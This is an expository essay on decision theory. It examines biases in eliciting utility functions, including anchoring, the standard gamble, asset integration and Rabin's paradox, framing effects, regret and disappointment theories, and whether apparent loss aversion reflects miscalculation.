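Suppose a woman's considered answer is 0.55, but the answer she states gives 20% weight to the analyst's starting number. She says 0.62 if he starts at 0.90 and 0.46 if he starts at 0.10. If the risk-neutral answer is 0.50, the first answer makes her look clearly cautious and the second slightly risk-seeking. The 20% is illustrative, and the actual weight will vary with the person and the procedure.

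A consistent bias also grows in the fractile method, because each answer is used in the next question. The woman who gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 named gains of $8,410 and $3,540 instead of $10,000 and $5,000, shortfalls of 16% and 29%. Her next answer would be $1,490 instead of $2,500, a shortfall of 40%.

Random errors behave differently because they partly cancel. Suppose utility is nearly linear and each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of $500. About half of the error in each answer passes into the next, so the standard deviation is still only about $570 by the third answer. But the points on the curve are then $2,500 apart, compared with $10,000 at the start, so an error of a few hundred dollars can make a straight section look sharply curved.

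Like the fractile method, the tradeoff method uses chaining. Wakker and Deneffe calculate that the error in its ninth answer would be three times the error in the first if the errors were independent. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random errors can become a systematic bias in the utility function as they pass from one answer to the next. Averaging over many clients would not remove this bias.

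### When the outcomes are life and death

Doctors and health researchers use a version of the probability question called the standard gamble. The patient imagines choosing between living in ill health for certain and accepting a treatment that will either cure her or kill her. The analyst varies the chance of a cure until she finds the options equally good. If death has a utility of 0 and full health has a utility of 1, the utility of the ill health equals that chance of a cure. A patient who would accept at most a 10% risk of death gives her condition a utility of 0.90.

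The patient can easily take her present condition as the reference point, so a cure is a gain and death is a loss. Suppose that on an undistorted scale her condition has a value of 0.80. A cure would gain her 0.20 and death would cost her 0.80. If she counts the loss double, she needs a chance p such that

p × 0.20 = (1 − p) × 2 × 0.80

This gives p of about 0.89. She will accept an 11% risk of death, whereas someone who did not give losses extra weight would accept 20%. For an operation with a 15% death rate, this difference determines whether the analyst recommends surgery. Wakker and Deneffe's results for years of life suggest that errors in this direction can be large even without a risk of immediate death, since the worst outcome in their gambles was six more years of life.

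The choice of the worst outcome may introduce another bias. Barbara McNeil and colleagues had measured how patients valued years of life, to help patients choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The gambles in their questions included a 50% chance of dying immediately. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, asked whether patients would seem less cautious if the worst outcome were death in a week.

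If a patient values years of life proportionally, replacing immediate death with death in a week should raise her certainty equivalent for an even gamble by only half a week. A change of several months would suggest that she was reacting to the idea of immediate death, not to the time she would lose. Bursztajn and Hamm had no data on this, but they noted that McNeil and colleagues later used death in a few months as the worst outcome.

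They also described patients for whom the standard question leaves out something important. A woman with a strong moral objection to suicide might refuse any gamble that includes immediate death, and the analyst would mistake her principle for an extreme dislike of risk. Another patient might prefer dying quickly during an operation to a slow decline, but she cannot express that preference if the gamble mentions only how long she will live.

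Analysts sometimes replace death with a milder outcome and convert the answer back to the usual scale. Suppose a patient's condition has a utility of 0.90 and the milder outcome has a utility of 0.40. If she is consistent, she should accept a treatment with an 83% chance of a cure and a 17% chance of the milder outcome, because 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.40 is about 0.90. If she insists on a 90% chance of a cure, as she did when the alternative was death, the converted utility is 0.94. The analyst then has two utilities for the same condition, and the second includes any error in the 0.40.

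Describing outcomes as survival or as deaths can also change people's answers. Kahneman and Tversky reported an experiment by McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery had the better five-year survival rate, but 10 of every 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. When told how many patients were still alive, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when told how many had died. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

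This experiment measured choices between treatments, so it doesn't show how much the wording would change a standard-gamble utility. But an analyst using a standard gamble must also choose a wording, asking either what chance of survival the patient would need or what risk of death she would accept. Even a modest effect could matter. If she asks for a 95% chance of survival under the first wording but accepts a 10% risk of death under the second, her utility drops from 0.95 to 0.90, and the largest risk she will take doubles from 5% to 10%.

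## Can people answer in terms of their total wealth?

Raiffa and Schlaifer's wording helps only if a person knows roughly what she owns and can judge how much better or worse another total would be. Few people know their total wealth offhand, and most gambles in utility experiments would change it by such a tiny fraction that the difference is hard to judge.

### What counts as assets?

Schlaifer counted net liquid assets, but an analyst could also count a person's savings, her net worth, or everything she expects to earn in her life. The choice matters a great deal for small stakes. Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility faces an even chance of winning or losing $100. The most she would pay to avoid the bet depends on what she counts:

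| What she counts | Amount | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending money | $1,000 | $5.01 |
| Savings | $5,000 | $1.00 |
| Net worth | $200,000 | 2.5 cents |
| Net worth and future earnings | $1,000,000 | half a cent |

*Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (van Erp, Linger and van Gelder, 2014) uses monthly spending money as the starting point. On its logarithmic utility curve, a student with $300 for the month would mind losing $200 about 2.15 times as much as she would enjoy winning it. For a man with $1 million to spend, who could win or lose $100,000, the ratio is only about 1.1. The student's ratio is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of loss aversion, although her curve has no kink. So a client who seems loss averse may just be thinking about this month's budget, though the fact sheet relies on introspection rather than data.

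Net worth is hard to measure even with excellent records. Andersen, Cox and colleagues, in *Asset Integration and Attitudes Toward Risk* (2018), obtained official wealth data for 442 people in Greater Copenhagen. Pensions made up about half of their total assets on average. The median person had about 66,000 kroner ($9,900) in the bank and 1.16 million kroner in pensions. The data left out cash, privately held companies and the value of an education, so a student loan counted as a debt with no matching asset. Twenty-one people appeared to have negative net worth. If an analyst tells a client that she has $200,000, mostly in a pension she cannot touch for twenty years, the client may reasonably keep thinking about her bank balance.

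Future earnings raise another difficulty, because a person can change them. Bostian and Heinzel (2025) write in *Robustness of inferences in risk and time experiments to lifecycle asset integration* that a researcher can account for resources outside a person's control by adjusting that person's level of wealth. A fixed state pension might be an example. But someone who loses $10,000 may be able to work longer or save less, and then the researcher has to model how the gamble affects those decisions too.

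The unit of measurement can determine which option looks safe. *On the Onassis Problem* (Laux and Schneeweiss, 1972) gives an example in which one option leaves a person with 1,000 marks for certain. The other leaves him with 800 marks if a basket of goods costs 8 marks, or 1,200 if it costs 12. The first option is safe when measured in marks, but it buys either 125 baskets or about 83, while the second always buys 100. Laux and Schneeweiss recommend a separate utility curve for each state of the world. An analyst who asks about assets several years from now should at least say what the money will buy.

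It is also unclear whose assets a manager should count. Suppose a company has $40 million and one of its divisions has $2 million. A manager in that division is considering a project with an even chance of gaining or losing $1 million. With logarithmic utility, avoiding the risk is worth about $12,500 if he counts the company's assets and about $268,000 if he counts only the division's. His own wealth may hardly change unless the project affects his bonus or he loses his job. If the analyst wants to know what is good for the company, he should ask about the company's total and find out whether its owners share the manager's attitude to risk. Otherwise the manager may answer with his own career in mind.

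### Does a small stake disappear beside a large total?

A woman with $200,000 who might win or lose $100 on a coin toss would end with $200,100 or $199,900. If she has logarithmic utility, she should risk the $100 for any prize above $100.05. If she instead thinks in changes from her present wealth and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, she will want a prize of at least $200. Asking her about totals could therefore lower the prize she demands by nearly $100. If she cares only about her final wealth, asking this way corrects an exaggerated fear of loss.

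A woman with $200,000 may accept a bet that would leave her with either $199,900 or $200,100 only because the two amounts sound alike, which is the problem with large numbers that Bell and colleagues described. Van Erp and colleagues suggest that someone with $1,000 to spend in a month would barely notice a change of less than $10. If the same 1% applied to net worth, she would barely notice a change of less than $2,000.

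Rubinstein suggests that someone comparing such totals might decide that the uncertainty hardly matters and ignore it. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), he suggests instead that people may choose by the average when the prizes are similar. Choosing by the average is sensible for small stakes, but ignoring the uncertainty could make a person's answers almost random. An analyst could distinguish the two habits by offering a slightly bad bet, such as an even chance of $199,890 or $200,100 instead of $200,000 for certain. Someone who works out the average will refuse it, while someone who treats the three amounts as equal may take it about half the time.

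Some evidence suggests that people notice small differences between large amounts. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by James Cox and colleagues with 41 German students. Most of the students preferred €50,000 for certain to an even chance of €49,900 or €50,110. The majority also took the sure amount at five other levels between €3,000 and €110,000. An arrangement with a casino gave them a small chance of playing for these amounts. They clearly still cared about €100, but they may have treated the sure amount as already theirs and €49,900 as a loss. The amounts were also prizes, not the students' own assets. The experiment suggests that large numbers alone do not make people neutral towards small risks.

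People might also measure gains and losses from zero assets. Every total would then be a gain, so loss aversion would have no effect, but people could still give too little weight to the better outcome. With Tversky and Kahneman's median weight of about 0.42 for an even chance of a gain, the woman with $200,000 would need a prize of about $138 to risk $100, so she would still reject a prize of $110.

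Zero assets is a more important boundary for someone with little money. If a woman with $5,000 might lose $10,000, the outcome stated as a total is $5,000 of debt, and she may react strongly to the word "debt". The logarithmic curve also cannot be used at zero, because utility falls without limit as assets approach it. Van Erp and colleagues avoid this by stopping the curve at the smallest amount that still matters to a person, such as the price of a packet of cigarettes.

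With larger stakes, the totals are at least far enough apart to compare. If the woman has $200,000 and logarithmic utility, she would pay more than $6,000 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $50,000, so an analyst could measure her caution even if she rounded her answers to the nearest thousand.

### Rabin's theorem

In 2000, Matthew Rabin published an argument that small stakes are not merely uninformative about a utility curve over total wealth. If a person regularly refuses favourable small bets, the curve that fits her refusals makes absurd predictions about large ones. Take someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The argument makes four assumptions:

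1. She maximises expected utility.
2. Her utility depends only on her final wealth.
3. Her utility curve is concave, so an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as she gets richer.
4. She would refuse the bet at every level of wealth.

Let w be her wealth and D the utility she would lose if it fell by $100. Because she refuses the bet, gaining $110 must add no more than D to her utility.

Now suppose she is $110 richer. She still refuses the bet, so another $110 adds no more utility than the last $100 did. On a concave curve, that last $100 supplied at most 10/11 of the utility of the first $110. The second $110 therefore adds at most 10/11 of D, the third at most (10/11)² of D, and so on. However large the prize, the utility it adds cannot exceed

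D(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11D

Losses grow in the opposite way. The first $100 costs her D, and the second costs at least as much because the curve is concave. She would also refuse the bet at w − 200, so losing a third $100 must cost at least as much utility as gaining $110 from there would add. The curve is at least as steep over that $110 as it is over the $100 just below w, so the $110 is worth at least 1.1D. The third and fourth $100 therefore cost at least 1.1D each. Repeating the argument shows that every further $200 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $200 before it. Losing $1,000 costs at least

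2D(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2D

This is more than 11D, so she must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, including a billion dollars.

Cox and Sadiraj give a simpler proof with a slightly weaker result, in which the loss has to be $1,680. In their proof, every extra $210 of wealth reduces the value of one more dollar to at most 10/11 of what it was. By the time she is $10,000 richer, she would value a dollar only about 1% as much as she does now.

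The fourth assumption is more restrictive than it looks. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility curve refuses the $110 bet only if she has less than $1,100, so the argument does not apply to her. But refusing the bet over a limited range of wealth can also have implausible consequences. Andersen and colleagues quote Rabin's example of a person who refuses it whenever she has between $100 and $300,000. If she has $290,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

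Even if we assume that people sometimes choose at random, it is not safe to extend a utility curve from small bets to decisions about a house or pension. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves similar results for noisy choices, and finds that small-stakes choices still lead to counterintuitive predictions about other stakes.

Refusing a small, favorable bet is even harder to explain when wealth is uncertain. Suppose a woman does not know exactly what her house and job will be worth next year, and someone offers her an even chance of losing $10 or winning $12. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) describes a background risk with a standard deviation of about $3,500. With that risk, taking the bet would never lower her chance of ending above any given level of wealth, and would raise it for some levels. She should therefore accept if she prefers more money to less, whatever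 the shape of her utility curve.

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) extends this result to every bounded gamble with a positive average payoff, given enough background risk of a suitable kind. Even prospect theory cannot explain a refusal unless the person ignores the background risk or chooses an option that is worse in this sense. The argument does not apply when an analyst asks the woman about exact totals, because those totals include no background risk. But such a question also assumes a certainty about her wealth that she will never have in real life.

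### Which assumption should go?

Rabin concluded that expected utility explains caution about small stakes poorly, and suggested loss aversion instead. Cox and Sadiraj replied that he had refuted only the version in which utility depends on final wealth. In their example, utility depends on income, and a person requires a gain of about $149 to risk $100, so she refuses to risk $100 for a gain of $110 at every level of wealth. Yet she requires only about $3,411 to risk $1,680, which is cautious but not absurd.

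Because that person's wealth has no effect on her attitude to risk, Cox and Sadiraj also proposed a model in which utility depends on wealth and income separately. In this model, a rich woman and a poor one can judge the same gamble differently, even though neither simply adds it to her wealth. An analyst using such a model would have to ask the same questions at several levels of wealth.

*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) gives a related explanation, in which a person judges a gamble separately from the risks she already faces. With one utility function in that paper, she always refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 but accepts an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $80,050.

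Rubinstein also rejects the second assumption, but he points out that dropping it creates a problem. Suppose a woman with $1,000 refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. But if she had nothing, she would prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000. Now suppose she starts with nothing, and someone gives her $1,000 and then lets her decide about the bet. Her two preferences conflict, and the model does not predict which she will follow. An analyst who asks about assets faces the same problem, because the client may express one preference in the interview and act on the other when offered the gamble.

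Rubinstein doubts that an absurd conclusion is enough to discard a theory. He uses similar reasoning to show that a rather impatient man would give up an apple a day for life, starting on day 18, to get one apple now. He thinks any set of assumptions will produce something absurd if people apply it far from the situations it was meant for.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an experiment on 77 students in Rotterdam. When they offered an even chance of losing €10 or winning €11, 88% refused. They then measured how each student weighted probabilities and adjusted the chances so that the gain and the loss carried equal weight. 87% still refused, so probability weighting could not explain the refusals.

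They also described the same final payments in two ways, much as Kahneman and Tversky had done in Problems 11 and 12. In one version, students received €11 and could then keep it or risk losing €10 to win another €11. In the other, they received €1 and chose between another €10 for certain and a gamble for €21 or nothing. In both versions, students could end up with €11 for certain or take a gamble, with the same chances, that left them with either €1 or €22. In the first version, 78% of students chose the safe option, compared with 62% in the second.

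Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. The difference of 16 percentage points is good evidence that the reference point matters, but "only" seems too strong. Most students still chose safely when nothing looked like a loss, which the researchers attribute to how people weight chances of gains. Some may also have treated the sure €10 as their reference point. The stakes were small, only two students in each of the four sessions played a choice for real, and the experiment did not ask anyone to think about their total wealth. An analyst can expect a change of wording to reduce this kind of caution, but many clients will probably remain cautious.

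### Do people's choices reflect the wealth they have?

Andersen and colleagues tested this directly by combining data on Danish people's wealth with the same people's choices between lotteries. Each of the 442 people made 60 choices, with prizes of up to 6,750 kroner (about $1,000), and had a 10% chance of being paid for one of them. Their average net wealth was about 3.07 million kroner ($463,000).

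The researchers combined wealth w and a prize y into a single quantity:

v = (ωw^ρ + y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ω is the weight that people give to their wealth, and ρ measures how easily wealth substitutes for prize money. If both are 1, v is w + y, and people fully integrate their assets. If ω is 0, they ignore their wealth. Utility is a power function of v, with another parameter that measures how cautious people are.

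The estimate of ω was about 0.000006. For someone with average wealth, this is like adding 19 kroner, or less than $3, to each prize. The estimate was not statistically different from zero, and even the top of its 95% confidence interval corresponds to about 150 kroner. When the researchers fitted the model to each person separately, 77% behaved as if they counted less than 10 kroner of their wealth, and nobody behaved as if they counted all of it.

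The estimates imply that an even chance of 100 or 5,000 kroner is worth about 1,350 kroner to the average person, although its average payoff is 2,550. People with the same power function over their total wealth would value the gamble at about 2,549 kroner. So an analyst who adds w to a client's answers about increments and then treats them as answers about total assets makes a very large error.

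In a separate test with 220 of the participants, Andersen and colleagues raised all the prizes together. One choice was between 2,700 kroner for certain and an even chance of 2,540 or 2,880. People were no less cautious about these choices than about the same gains and losses around much smaller amounts. This supports Rabin's fourth assumption, but only over a range of a few hundred dollars.

The study has important limitations. Each person's actual wealth stayed the same, so the main estimate depends on comparing richer people with poorer ones and assuming they have the same underlying preferences. If rich people were naturally more or less cautious, the estimate of ω would be misleading. The researchers also treated wealth as certain. The type of wealth may matter too. After the researchers accounted for age, income and other characteristics, people with more money in the bank were less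 cautious, but those who held an unusually large share of their wealth in liquid form seemed to integrate it even less than others did.

Nobody reminded the participants of their wealth or asked them to choose between totals, so the results show only that people do not integrate their assets on their own. They may still be able to do so when prompted. To test whether asset questions help, researchers could tell half of the participants their recorded wealth and add it to every prize on the screen. If those participants' choices varied more with their wealth than the other half's did, the wording would have the effect Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted.

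The main finding seems to hold outside Denmark too. *Narrow framing in risk aversion experiments* (2025) repeats the analysis with three experiments on a representative Dutch sample. People again judged the prizes separately from their personal wealth, and also from their household wealth, personal income and household income. The result held across different stakes, payment schemes and ways of measuring attitudes to risk. The Dutch wealth figures came from surveys, so they are probably less accurate than the Danish records, but two such different sources are unlikely to have the same errors.

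An earlier field study, Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), combined risky choices in Paraguay with survey data on income. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, her results also suggest that people judged the gamble separately from their wealth. But each household made only one choice, so testing Rabin's argument with her data requires assuming that all the households had the same preferences, as Andersen and colleagues note.

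Wealth may matter more when people make large financial decisions. In *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues studied Swedish lottery winners. Because chance determined who won, they could measure the effect of wealth without assuming that rich and poor people have the same preferences. A windfall of $100,000 reduced the share of risky assets in a household's portfolio by about five percentage points.

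This could mean that richer people become more cautious, or that they take their future earnings into account. Suppose a woman has $300,000 in savings, expects another $150,000 in secure earnings, and wants 40% of the total in shares. She should put $180,000 in shares, which is 60% of her savings. If she wins $100,000, she should raise this to $220,000, which is only 55% of her savings, now $400,000, even though her attitude to risk has not changed. An analyst who saw only her savings could easily conclude that she had become more cautious. Briggs and colleagues confirm that their result is compatible with constant relative risk aversion. For decisions of this size, an analyst needs to ask about future earnings as well as current assets.

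## Is it a mistake to value gains and losses rather than final positions?

Raiffa's word "illusion" implies that people who answer differently when a question is worded in gains and losses are making a mistake. Rabin's theorem shows that a utility curve over total wealth explains people's caution badly, but it doesn't show whether that caution is reasonable. To establish that valuing changes is a mistake, one has to show that it breaks a rule people have good reason to follow or leaves them worse off by their own standards.

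### Why the description should not matter

Tversky and Kahneman defended invariance, the rule that describing the same options differently should not change a person's preference. They compared choosing between options to judging which of two mountains is taller. If one mountain looks taller from the valley and the other looks taller from a ridge, at least one impression is wrong, because the mountains have not changed.

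A person who breaks this rule lets whoever words the question influence her choices. A woman with Tversky and Kahneman's median values would value the gamble in Problem 12 at $218 more than the same gamble in Problem 11. If she traded at those values, a dealer could buy the gamble from her as described in Problem 11 and sell it back as described in Problem 12, leaving her with the same gamble and $218 less.

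Descriptions also affected choices when people had a chance of playing for real money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 81 people to choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% chose the larger prize. Another 85 people read about a two-stage game with a 75% chance of leaving with nothing after the first stage. If they got through, they would receive either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. The overall chances were again 25% and 20%, yet only 26% chose the larger prize. Most seem to have treated the $30 as certain, although they had only a one-in-four chance of getting it, so "illusion" is a fair word for the effect.

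### Two reasonable choices that make a bad pair

Tversky and Kahneman also showed that judging gambles separately can cost people money. They asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then choose an option in each. The table gives the share who chose each option.

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Gain $240 (84%) | 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
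| Second decision | Lose $750 (13%) | 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

The most popular combination, chosen by 73% of the students, was the sure gain with the gamble on losses. Only 3% chose the opposite combination. But adding up the outcomes gives

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and gamble on losses | 240 − 0 = +$240 | 240 − 1,000 = −$760 |
| Gamble on gains and sure loss | 1,000 − 750 = +$250 | 0 − 750 = −$750 |

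The unpopular combination is $10 better in both columns, so in decision theory it dominates the popular one. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, whatever her attitude to risk. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined outcomes to 86 people, all of them chose it. People made much the same mistake as before in a modified version of the paired problem with real payoffs.

This is the clearest error in the whole debate, but it came from taking the two decisions separately as well as from counting gains and losses. A woman who counts changes from her present wealth will avoid it if she adds the two decisions together first, and someone who thinks strictly in total assets can still make it if she takes them one at a time.

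Suppose a woman has $50,000 and logarithmic utility. In one decision, she can gain $9,000 for certain or take an even chance of gaining $20,000 or nothing. Her certainty equivalent for the gamble is $9,161, so she takes it. In the other, she can lose $32,500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $20,000 or $40,000. The gamble would leave her with $30,000 or $10,000, which she values at about $17,321. She prefers the sure loss because it leaves her with $17,500. Together, her choices leave her with $37,500 or $17,500, while the two options she rejected would have left her with $39,000 or $19,000.

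Restating each decision in asset positions would not have helped her, because each set of totals would have left out the other decision. The analyst has to put both decisions into the same totals.

Harvey proved that almost everyone can have this problem. Someone who follows expected utility but makes each decision separately can be sure of avoiding dominated combinations only if her attitude to a given dollar gamble is the same at every level of gain or loss, as it would be with an exponential utility curve. Harvey then considered investments, where returns multiply. An investor might prefer a sure gain of 6% to a one-in-four chance of gaining 25%, and also prefer a three-in-four chance of losing 20% to a sure loss of 15%. Together, these choices will either gain 6% or lose 15.2%, while the opposite choices would either gain 6.25% or lose 15%, with the same probabilities. To be sure of avoiding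 such combinations, she needs the same attitude to a given percentage gamble at every level of wealth. Only someone who is indifferent to risk meets both conditions.

Harvey concluded that dominance across separate decisions demands too much to be a rule of rationality, but his theorem could equally be a reason to combine decisions whenever possible. People can notice that one combination pays $10 more without becoming indifferent to risk. The difficulty with combining decisions is practical. As Tversky and Kahneman noted, people choosing a whole portfolio of investments could hardly combine all the possibilities without a computer.

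### When winning and losing are part of the outcome

The philosopher Douglas MacLean, writing in the same 1985 volume as Raiffa, compared two people who finish with the money they started with. One gets a windfall and gambles it away, while the other has his wallet stolen and wins the money back in a lottery. MacLean thought it obvious that these experiences are very different, and that whether we are winning or losing can matter more than where we end up. An analyst who records "no change" for both may be the one making the mistake.

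Raiffa accepted more of this than his remark about illusions suggests. His chapter points out that analysts valuing a marketing plan already put a price on lost goodwill or market share, as well as counting cash. He then imagined a kibitzer, an onlooker who keeps commenting on someone else's decisions, such as a spouse or a business partner. If a woman will hear about her $10,000 loss for years, the comments are part of the outcome. Raiffa saw no reason to treat them differently if they came from her own mind as regret, guilt or disappointment, which may be even harder to escape than a business partner.

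He then asked how much such a feeling was worth. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, which Raiffa restated in dollars, people chose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400, and a 1% chance of nothing. Of the 72 people who answered, 82% took the sure amount. One of them might say she would never forgive herself if she gambled and got nothing. Suppose she would find that result as bad as losing $50 without any regret. The regret then costs her $50, but only one time in a hundred, so getting rid of it in advance is worth about 50 cents. Raiffa thought she might pay $1 or $2.

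The gamble pays $2,409 on average, so someone who otherwise cared only about averages would have to value avoiding regret at $900 to find the sure amount equally good. For the woman with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, the figure is about $800. Some people who were troubled by regret told Raiffa, after considering it openly, that they would not pay much to be free of it. Regret is therefore a legitimate reason for a choice once it is given a dollar value, but that value is often too small to justify the choice. When the options are nearly equal, though, a small value is enough, as Harvey's $7 reward for any gain showed.

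Having to answer for a result can matter more. Raiffa imagined three trapped miners who are certain to die unless a fourth tries to rescue them. The attempt has a one-in-five chance of saving everyone, and otherwise all four die. Trying leads to 3.2 deaths on average, compared with 3 if the fourth miner stays, but many people would want him to go. Now suppose the three have only a 25% chance of dying without a rescue. An attempt would cut that to 20%, but the rescuer would also die if it failed. Many people would then want him to stay.

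Someone who counted only deaths and followed expected utility could not choose this way, because the chances of death in the second problem are a quarter of those in the first. But the outcomes also differ in other ways. Doing nothing in the first problem means abandoning three people to certain death. In the second, a manager who sends the rescuer may have to explain why a fourth person died when the others would probably have survived anyway.

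Raiffa's colleague David Bell had formalized regret in 1982. He measured it by comparing the assets a person receives with the most she could have received from another choice. Two people with identical assets can therefore have different outcomes, because their regret can differ. In 1985 he treated disappointment similarly, except that it depends on the other possible results of the gamble the person chose.

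These theories require the analyst to specify more than the payoffs. Bell and colleagues imagine a patient, Ms Jones, who is choosing between two treatments and asks whether she will find out how the one she rejects would have turned out. If she never finds out, she may have less to regret. Utility questions usually leave this information out, whether they are worded in terms of total assets or gains and losses.

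Harvey's rewards and penalties are simpler because they depend only on whether the person gains or loses. They also show which rule someone breaks if she is cautious about gains and takes risks with losses. Suppose she behaves this way both when she has $50,000 and when she has $60,000. Gambles that end between those amounts are all gains if she starts from $50,000, so she is cautious about them, but they are all losses if she starts from $60,000, so she takes risks. No single curve over total assets can produce both attitudes. She can still satisfy every axiom of expected utility at each level of wealth, and the only rule she breaks is that her preferences should not depend on where she starts. If she really feels differently about reaching $55,000 from above than from below, it is hard to see why breaking that rule is irrational.

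Valuing gains and losses may still be bad for other people. A manager who gambles with his company's money to avoid reporting a loss is protecting himself at the owners' expense. Harvey suggests analysing such a decision twice, once with the manager's feelings and once without. He quotes a passage in which Bell similarly suggests that expected utility may be right to leave some concerns out, since a formal analysis can keep a person's intuition from leading to an inefficient decision.

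### Which differences count?

MacLean also attacked the comparison with mountains. A mountain's height does not depend on anyone's point of view, so we can check which impression is right. Decision theorists usually refuse to say that one option is better than another independently of what the chooser prefers, so they have nothing similar to check against. They can insist that two descriptions present the same choice, but that is often what is in dispute.

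His main example was Russian roulette with a six-shooter. How much would you pay to have one of four bullets removed? And how much to have both bullets removed if there were only two? Most people would pay more in the second case, where they can eliminate the danger. Under expected utility, however, the answers should be equal. Let death have a utility of 0 and assume that money is worthless to the dead. If w is your wealth and x the most you would pay, the two cases give

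½u(w − x) = ⅓u(w), and 1 × u(w − x) = ⅔u(w)

Both reduce to u(w − x) = ⅔u(w).

Raiffa had defended this kind of conclusion by redescribing such problems in two stages. In the roulette example, the stages are two revolvers. The first contains either three bullets or none, and you can do nothing about it. The second contains two bullets, which you can pay to remove. Whether the first revolver is loaded should not affect what you would pay, because the second matters only if you survive the first. Your overall chances are the same as in the four-bullet case if the first revolver is loaded, and the same as in the two-bullet case if it is empty.

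MacLean was not persuaded. He agreed that the redescription leaves the chances of survival unchanged, but thought it hides that only one of the original cases lets you remove the risk completely. This difference can affect how you explain your choice to others and how they judge it.

His objection is strongest when the situations differ in what a person can do or what has happened to her, and weaker when only the wording differs. Someone who loses her wallet has suffered a loss, but someone who reads "lose 500" in Problem 12 ends up with the same money as if she had read "gain 500" in Problem 11. MacLean himself noted that regret theory normally takes the reference point from a person's actual assets, so it cannot explain why wording would change the reference point.

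Utility elicitation is an extreme case, because the wording comes from the interview rather than from the decision itself. The client neither gains nor loses anything by answering, and when she faces the real decision, perhaps months later, it may be described quite differently. If the word "loss" upset her only during the interview, the analyst has no reason to include her reaction in the utility function.

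Admitting too many differences is also dangerous. Raiffa warned that an observer who can appeal to regret, envy, elation and guilt after the fact can rationalise almost any behaviour. One sceptic in his seminar worried that she might regret having acknowledged her regret.

The philosopher John Broome described a man who would rather visit Rome than climb mountains, would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather climb mountains than stay at home. His preferences seem circular. But he can deny this by saying that staying at home when he could have been climbing is cowardly, which makes it a different outcome from staying at home when he could have been in Rome. If every such difference is allowed, nobody can ever have inconsistent preferences. Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

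This rule rightly focuses the argument on the reasons for a preference, but it does not settle whether embarrassment at a loss is a good one. People will disagree about that. A decision analyst can often avoid the philosophical question by checking whether the proposed reason fits the person's other choices.

Suppose a woman prefers a 75% chance of losing $1,100 to a sure loss of $750, and explains that she hates to lose anything at all. If she is otherwise indifferent to risk, the penalty she attaches to any loss must be worth at least $300, because

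750 + 300 = 0.75 × (1,100 + 300)

A sure loss of $1 must then be as bad for her as losing $301 without the penalty. She should prefer a 10% chance of losing $2,000, which costs her only $230 on average, including the penalty. If she would rather lose the dollar, a fixed penalty cannot explain her first choice. She might reply that larger losses are more embarrassing, but that would have consequences for other choices, which the analyst could also check. So describing outcomes in more detail cannot justify every choice, as long as the person has to apply the same description to later choices.

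### Taste or miscalculation?

People may value gambles oddly simply because they find them hard to work out. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random, so 90 boxes of $25 and ten empty ones gave a 90% chance of $25. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. Someone who understands a mirror has no reason to value it at more or less than its average.

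The 184 people in the main experiment nevertheless made similar errors in both versions. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. This pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

Oprea also measured how large a prize people needed to accept an even chance of losing $10. With a prize of $14, the mirror of this gamble pays $2 for certain, so anyone who refuses it gives up $2. Many people refused mirrors like this, and apparent loss aversion in the mirrors was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries. People who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

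If these results are right, much of what looks like a dislike of losses is poor calculation, and Raiffa's suspicion of gains and losses looks more justified. But the effects were weaker among 113 students playing for five times as much, whose loss aversion was only 54% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that the experiment mostly measured confusion. They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued most mirrors at or very near their certain payoff, but valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the research blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25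 above a 90% chance of it.

Confusion can easily produce the same pattern. Suppose 80% of people correctly value the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 at $2.50, while the other 20% are inattentive and answer $12.50, halfway between nothing and $25. The average is then $4.50, so the group seems to overvalue small chances. For a 90% chance, the same inattention lowers the average from $22.50 to $20.50, so the group seems to undervalue large chances, although the median is correct in both cases.

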